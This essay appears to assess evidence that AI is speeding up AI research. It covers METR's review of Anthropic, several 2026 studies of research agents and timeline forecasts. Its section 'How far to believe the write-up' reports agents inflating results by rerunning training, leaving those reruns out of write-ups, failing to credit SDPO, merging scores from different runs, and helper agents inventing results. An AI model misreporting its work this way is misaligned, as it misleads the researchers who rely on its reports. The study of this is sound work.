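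The number of papers in mathematics is a poor measure of their value, so METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems. It found that AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration. That evidence has since become stronger because of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the field closest to AI research. One of its seven records is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. AI was credited with five contributions, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. By comparison, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, a training method people developed in 2024, cut the time by 21% on its own. The post also describes an AI system that improved one piece of code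 for predicting protein structures by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who set the task said the system's strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

The public record may be missing a lot, because AI companies have good reasons to keep their discoveries about training secret. Google DeepMind did say in 2025, though, that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important calculation in training Gemini by 23%. That calculation is a small part of training, so the total time fell by only 1%.

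One of METR's flat records has also changed abruptly since August. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows as n^ω, and mathematicians have been lowering the best known value of ω since 1969. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. According to Root.cz, OpenAI proved on 24 November that the lowest possible value is 2.25. This reduction is about 50 times as large as the previous six combined.

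Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, so the result could eventually matter for AI. But a lower exponent saves time only if someone can write a version of the algorithm that runs fast on real hardware at the matrix sizes people use.

### Four tests on AI research

AI research is an obvious place to check whether the ability carries over from artificial worlds, because its experiments also run on computers. In four studies from 2026, agents attempted AI research with different amounts of freedom.

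Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave agents the most to do in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro started from published papers, proposed ideas and planned experiments. Claude models wrote the code and the resulting papers.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on research questions that were already fixed. It removed the new method from each of five prominent 2025 conference papers, but kept the paper's data, its scoring program and the earlier methods it had improved on. The agent had to invent a method that beat the earlier ones.

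Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how far people can control the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike those it was prepared for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

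Epoch AI, a research group, set agents a narrower goal in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that beat SDPO, a strong, recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They had no internet access, and the two main models' training ended too early to include anything about SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors.

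| Study | Main models | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra, January | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | A finished paper | 1 of 4 |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues, February | GPT-5 | Beating the earlier methods | 1 of 15 runs |
| Kirgis and colleagues, July | Claude Opus 4.8 | A paper good enough for a top conference | 0 of 2 |
| Owen and Bye, October | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Share of SDPO's improvement | 15% for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |

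Both successes need qualifying. Trehan and Chopra's agents produced a paper showing that a plausible way to detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards doesn't work well. It was one of 48 papers accepted out of 254 submitted to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. But people had helped select the idea, noticed defects in some of the output and toned down the claims.

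In the successful *ResearchGym* run, the agent had to explain a model's predictions about data that change over time. It beat the best earlier method by 11.5% and also beat the original paper's method. The 11.5% figure averages two measures, and the agent was 31% better than the earlier method on one but 8% worse on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues still credit it with a novel approach that complements the original paper's.

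GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the two methods are compared after similar amounts of training time, and 35% if you ignore how much its method slowed training down. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying existing techniques.

Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's best models can do. METR's note quotes Anthropic as saying it limited the model's help with developing frontier LLMs. The examples given, such as pretraining pipelines and chip design, don't include later-stage training, so it is unclear whether the limits affected this test.

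### When the agent already has the idea

Agents can fail even when they are given a good idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues described the core of the withheld method to GPT-5, but none of the runs with this hint beat the earlier methods. In one run, the agent had to train a program to generate artificial experience for another program to learn from. It described the idea correctly, but its generator never produced anything, and it scored 71, compared with about 4,100 in the original paper.

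Newer models show the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was still working on its study, and both had apparently learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but neither model matched the original. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the original.

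Kirgis and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented computers that crashed. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors complained about the agents' choice of experiments and their conclusions, but hardly at all about code that didn't run.

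This is partly because Claude Opus 4.8 is much newer than GPT-5. Keeping experiments running is also different from getting a new method to work. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Someone who knew that SDPO had worked for other people would suspect a bug before abandoning it. The model could evidently write and run the experiments, so it may have had trouble interpreting a bad result.

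### Deciding what a result means

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study began with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave up on most of them very quickly. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The one designing a detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data, and then argued that no detector of that kind could work. One of the paper's original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example".

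More money or time would probably not have helped much, because both runs ended with over half the budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It also ran experiments that were too small to support its conclusions.

Criticism didn't help the agents much either. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer Kirgis and colleagues built for them rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. One expert, David Africa, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

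That reviewer's results don't show that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, because the reviewer was never given a good paper and may reject everything. Giving it the two human papers would have been a simple check.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards writing about a negative result. Some of the study's leaders openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, the scores were 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, so modest bias in the grading wouldn't change the outcome. The researchers spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and have released the logs for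 one of the two papers.

Older models made cruder errors of judgment. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, training hit a time limit when it was only 1% complete, so the coding agent replaced the planning method it was supposed to test with a simpler standard one. In another, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

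The *ResearchGym* agents' ideas also varied little. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at one task, teaching a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. Every attempt combined the same two known techniques under a different name. Bisht and colleagues found a similar lack of variety when they asked a dozen models for hypotheses.

### How far to believe the write-up

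Owen and Bye found that both models knowingly inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many runs can make a useless method look good, as with the noisy readings in ARIA's alloy task. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

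The write-ups also described in detail methods that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods came from. Astra based its method on SDPO without mentioning SDPO, even though it had searched the starting code for that name.

In *ResearchGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the good scores from two versions of its method as if one version had achieved both. The task was to match pictures to captions and captions to pictures. One version scored 79% in the first direction and 0.1% in the second, and the other did the reverse. Garikaparthi and colleagues noticed this and threw the results out.

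But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence was poor. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a score, so a lucky run could make them look successful, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers who read the whole paper. The studies also used different models, so this is only a guess. If the guess is right, false claims will be more common in research with a clear score, which is also where agents are otherwise most useful. Having someone else rerun the experiments would expose many of these claims, but each attempt takes 3,000 processor-hours.

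### Which failures also appear in artificial worlds

Several of these failures closely resemble ones from rule games and invented worlds.

| Failure in AI research | Similar failure in an artificial world |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 finished with over half its budget unspent and a paper that its own reviewer rejected | Opus 4.7 submitted a wrong law of motion with 11 of 16 rounds unused |
| Opus 4.8 had no fresh approach once its first hypotheses failed | GPT-5.2-Chat ran out of ideas about meaning and guessed rules about spelling |
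| Opus 4.5 saw that a training log had been frozen for hours and assumed the output was delayed | Opus 4.7 measured a force it couldn't explain and blamed noise |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol oversold methods that did little | Agents in the drone game declared success with losing designs |

The resemblance between these failures suggests that tests in artificial worlds measure something that matters in research. But both kinds of test produce so many failures that anyone who looks for similar pairs will find some.

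The agents' habit of dropping a promising idea too early has no clear counterpart in rule games, where the usual mistake is to hold on to a wrong hypothesis. Every test in those games returns a correct result, so a single counterexample is enough to reject a rule. In AI research, an experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, the dataset is too small or the code has a bug. An agent that treats every failure as a counterexample will throw away good ideas. A designer could test for this by building a world in which the instruments sometimes break.

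The poor choice of data is also a new problem. In an invented world, the agent can only use the instruments the designer provides, and those are usually suitable for finding the law. Agents in *Unsatz* usually collected good enough data but drew the wrong theory from it. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the data were a large part of the problem, because the agents relied on artificial or hand-picked examples that couldn't answer the question.

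Longer projects also expose failures that rarely appear in short games. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. In *ResearchGym*, GPT-5 mostly stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the remaining time on retries and debugging.

None of these studies directly tested whether the ability transfers. Such a test would give the same models a set of invented worlds and a set of unpublished research questions, and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the two best models in *Unsatz*, but their results on Epoch AI's task can't show whether the ability transfers, because both already had information about SDPO.

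The newest models have had even less testing of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The result is relevant because Epoch AI's staff do research about AI, but they analyse trends and write reports, which is different work from inventing a training method.

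## What this implies about how close automated AI research is

Since nobody has tested whether skill in artificial worlds carries over to research, any forecast based on those worlds needs an argument to connect the two. The argument for early automation runs as follows:

1. LLMs can find laws in domains they have never seen.
2. They become reliable at whatever they can already do some of the time.
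3. AI research needs no further ability that they lack.
4. They will therefore soon be able to do AI research by themselves.

*General Reasoning in LLMs* relies on the first two claims but draws a weaker conclusion. It gives an 85% chance that LLMs will eventually contribute meaningfully to AI research, without specifying a date.

GPT-6 Astra solved more than half of the invented worlds in *Unsatz*, which is good evidence that LLMs can find unfamiliar laws. But the model seldom noticed altered physics in simulated rooms where it had no task.

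METR's time horizons support the claim about reliability, at least for tasks that a program can score.

The claim that research needs only the skills tested in invented worlds has the least support, because those tests don't measure whether a model can choose a good question or make sense of a confusing result. In the Epoch AI and Kirgis studies, agents could run experiments but often drew bad conclusions from them.

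Even if all three claims were true, we would need separate evidence that automated AI research will arrive soon. Researchers haven't tested models released over several years on the same invented worlds, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Arguing from failure to a long wait

Sceptics can make the opposite argument from the same studies:

1. LLMs fail at many small artificial worlds.
2. They fail because they lack something that scaling won't supply.
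3. AI research can't speed up much without it.
4. People will take a long time to find it.
5. Automated AI research is therefore far away.

The failures are real, but they go out of date quickly, as the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

The idea that models lack some necessary ability is harder to dismiss, because in some worlds the best models never considered the right kind of law, however many times they tried. But the apparent lack may come from the settings, as it partly did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

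Artificial worlds provide almost no evidence on whether research can speed up without the missing ability, or on how long it would take to find that ability. We need evidence from the companies that build the models to answer those questions.

### What people mean by automation

People often run together three claims about those companies:

- AI speeds up researchers, who still choose the questions and direct the work.
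- AI does most research tasks, while people set the goals and check the results.
- AI runs research alone, from choosing the questions to interpreting the answers.

A company could double its pace through faster coding without being close to replacing its researchers.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence that AI speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They saw unreleased models' benchmark scores and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff.

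METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results from several other methods.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
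|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which is usually easier than leading.

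How much of the speed-up is due to AI is less certain. METR guessed about 80%, mostly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's point about training, because money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments, but it makes the 80% estimate less certain.

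A new training method can also speed up progress a lot without AI doing the research. In a separate analysis of data since 2023, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. METR's baseline period already included the first year of such models, so they don't easily explain what happened after October 2025.

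Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had further doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. This is a sensible reason, but the public still has to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

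Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. The company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR later reviewed that report along with non-public data and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

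### Why employees report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

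METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had surveyed 349 technical workers and explained that such answers tend to be too high because people with an AI assistant take on extra tasks that the assistant does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. If you make 20 charts in the time one used to take, and only two are useful, you work 20 times as fast but produce only about twice as much value.

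Counting code has a similar problem, because a line of code may not be worth as much as before. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the value of a line hadn't changed and fitted several standard economic models to this figure. Every model implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

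To see why the assumption matters, suppose each research project needs equal amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, a researcher could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would therefore mean that either researchers have found valuable ways to use more code per project, or much of the new code is worth less. One reader of Kwa's note described something like the second possibility: AI makes product ideas easier to test, but good ones turn up about as often as before.

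### How much of the work Claude leads

AI doesn't yet do most research tasks, even under supervision, but Anthropic may be moving towards that. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the estimate has the usual problems of an LLM judge, and the work Claude "led" may still have involved a lot of human help.

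If Claude's 26% had been added to the work people would have done anyway, the total would be about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). That is well short of the acceleration METR attributes to AI, which fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that most of the gain comes from assistance.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, extended these figures into the future. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes his projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But a share that grew from 1% to 26% in six months has doubled nearly five times, and two more doublings would take it past 100%, so its growth has to slow. When it slows depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, and a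 company will normally hand the easiest ones to AI first.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The policy counts either an observed or an expected speed-up. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, by people with unusually good information. Cotra, who had read METR's report but didn't work on it, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

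### Research with nobody in charge

There is very little evidence that AI can run research alone. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't claim to have automated AI research either. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company had not reached the point where AI designs and builds its own successor, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

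### Speeding up without better ideas

Suppose a researcher has a long list of plausible ideas, one in ten of which will work, and each takes a week to code and test. The researcher finds one that works about every ten weeks. If an agent cuts the time to one day per idea, they find one every two weeks, although neither the researcher nor the agent has become better at thinking of hypotheses. Several agents testing different ideas at once would find successful ones faster still.

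This works best when a test costs little to score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, models have time horizons about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The post's author had expected about four times.

A lot of AI development is also easy to score because a computer can measure the result, as in two examples from METR's note on the pace of discovery. METR quotes OpenAI's account of how GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a component that helps a larger model produce text faster. The resulting improvements raised efficiency by more than 15%. METR also lists a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, in which an AI system cut the record time by about 23%.

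But METR saw no clear acceleration in the best public results on optimisation problems, so easy scoring can't be enough by itself. The lack of acceleration puzzled METR, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported improving the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little money. One possible reason is company secrecy. Another is that AI finds many small improvements while the large ones still depend on people.

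### Computing power, judgement and checking

Faster researchers still have to share computers. An idea for training LLMs may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, so someone eventually has to pay for a large run. Suppose, as a rough model, that the pace of progress R depends equally on research labour L and computing power C:

R ∝ √(L × C)

If computing power stays the same, labour must become about 2.9 (1.7²) times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. A 12-fold gain in labour productivity would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, more than METR's highest plausible figure. Either the employees' estimates are too high or labour matters less than this model assumes.

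Better judgement about which experiments to run can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If a team can run 50 large experiments a year and one in 50 succeeds, an agent that raised the odds to one in 25 would double the team's successes with the same number of experiments. AI researchers call this ability "research taste", and TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many people consider it the main reason humans are still involved. The agents in the Kirgis study seem to have had little of it, since they dropped promising ideas after a few hours.

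Checking results also takes human time. If agents report twice as many results, people have twice as much to check unless they trust the agents more or have better automatic tests. Anthropic's own tests are becoming less useful for this. According to Benzinga, the company said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations were starting to saturate, meaning that models do so well on them that further improvements no longer show.

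In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months, whether from computing power, data or algorithms. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Forecasts since METR's report

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In February the scenario had still seemed too aggressive. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo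 and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median date for it had been around 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

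METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The forecasters use this figure, then estimate the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
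| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would move several dates at once.

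The February date also relies on a model that had just failed an important test. Even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, the August version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters looked for the reason but didn't reach a firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match the new observation is a standard way to update a model, but here it means relying on the few runs that were least likely under the model. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

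METR's uncertainty matters a great deal here. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, near the low end of what METR considers plausible, and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so that result would have surprised far fewer people.

TheZvi agrees that timelines should get shorter but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among those most worried about AI, the more common view is that extreme risks are a few years away.

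Naam disagrees more strongly, arguing that the forecasters rely on benchmark scores that exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths predicted from the capability index are 33 times those AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A 33-fold increase takes about five doublings, or 18 months if real-world task lengths double at the pace METR reported in November, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October.

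The Redwood Research post estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks at AI companies is only a factor of two or three. This figure and Naam's measure different things, because the post uses a 50% success rate, while Naam uses 80% and compares against extrapolated task lengths.

Naam's data are stronger evidence against the idea that AI will soon run research alone than against METR's estimate of the current speed-up, because an assistant that reliably handles only 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher many hours a week.

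### Whether a missing ingredient would cause a long delay

Many sceptics expect long timelines because they think LLMs need a new paradigm, such as a network that keeps learning after training ends. Some people reply that a new paradigm might not take long to find. AI companies currently get good returns from scaling, so they have little reason to search hard for alternatives. If those returns stopped, the companies could redirect thousands of researchers, enormous amounts of computing power and their AI agents to the search.

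Agents that can't learn continually can still write the code for a model that might, run it and measure what it learns. Methods have also changed quickly in the recent past. LLMs solved almost none of the disguised Blocksworld puzzles until OpenAI trained a model to reason at length, and that model solved about half of them.

The best objection to this is that a search needs a way to recognise success, and new paradigms often look bad at first. Neural networks did worse than rival methods at many tasks for decades, until people had enough data and computing power to train large ones. An automated search that kept whatever scored best in a small test would probably have discarded them. Agents already make this kind of mistake with ideas that work, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when it abandoned SDPO.

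Continual learning is also slow to test, because a fair trial of an agent meant to get better at a job over months may itself take months. Running a thousand trials at once would help only if computing power were plentiful and the designs differed enough to be worth comparing, but models tend to produce the same few ideas.

If what the agents lack is research taste, they would need people to guide the search for it, though they could still make those people faster. If people alone would take ten years to find it, they would take about six years at 1.7 times the speed and two years at five times the speed. The new-paradigm argument is therefore a good reason not to be confident in long timelines, but it supports short ones only if AI can speed up the uncertain, poorly scored part of research much more than anyone has yet shown.
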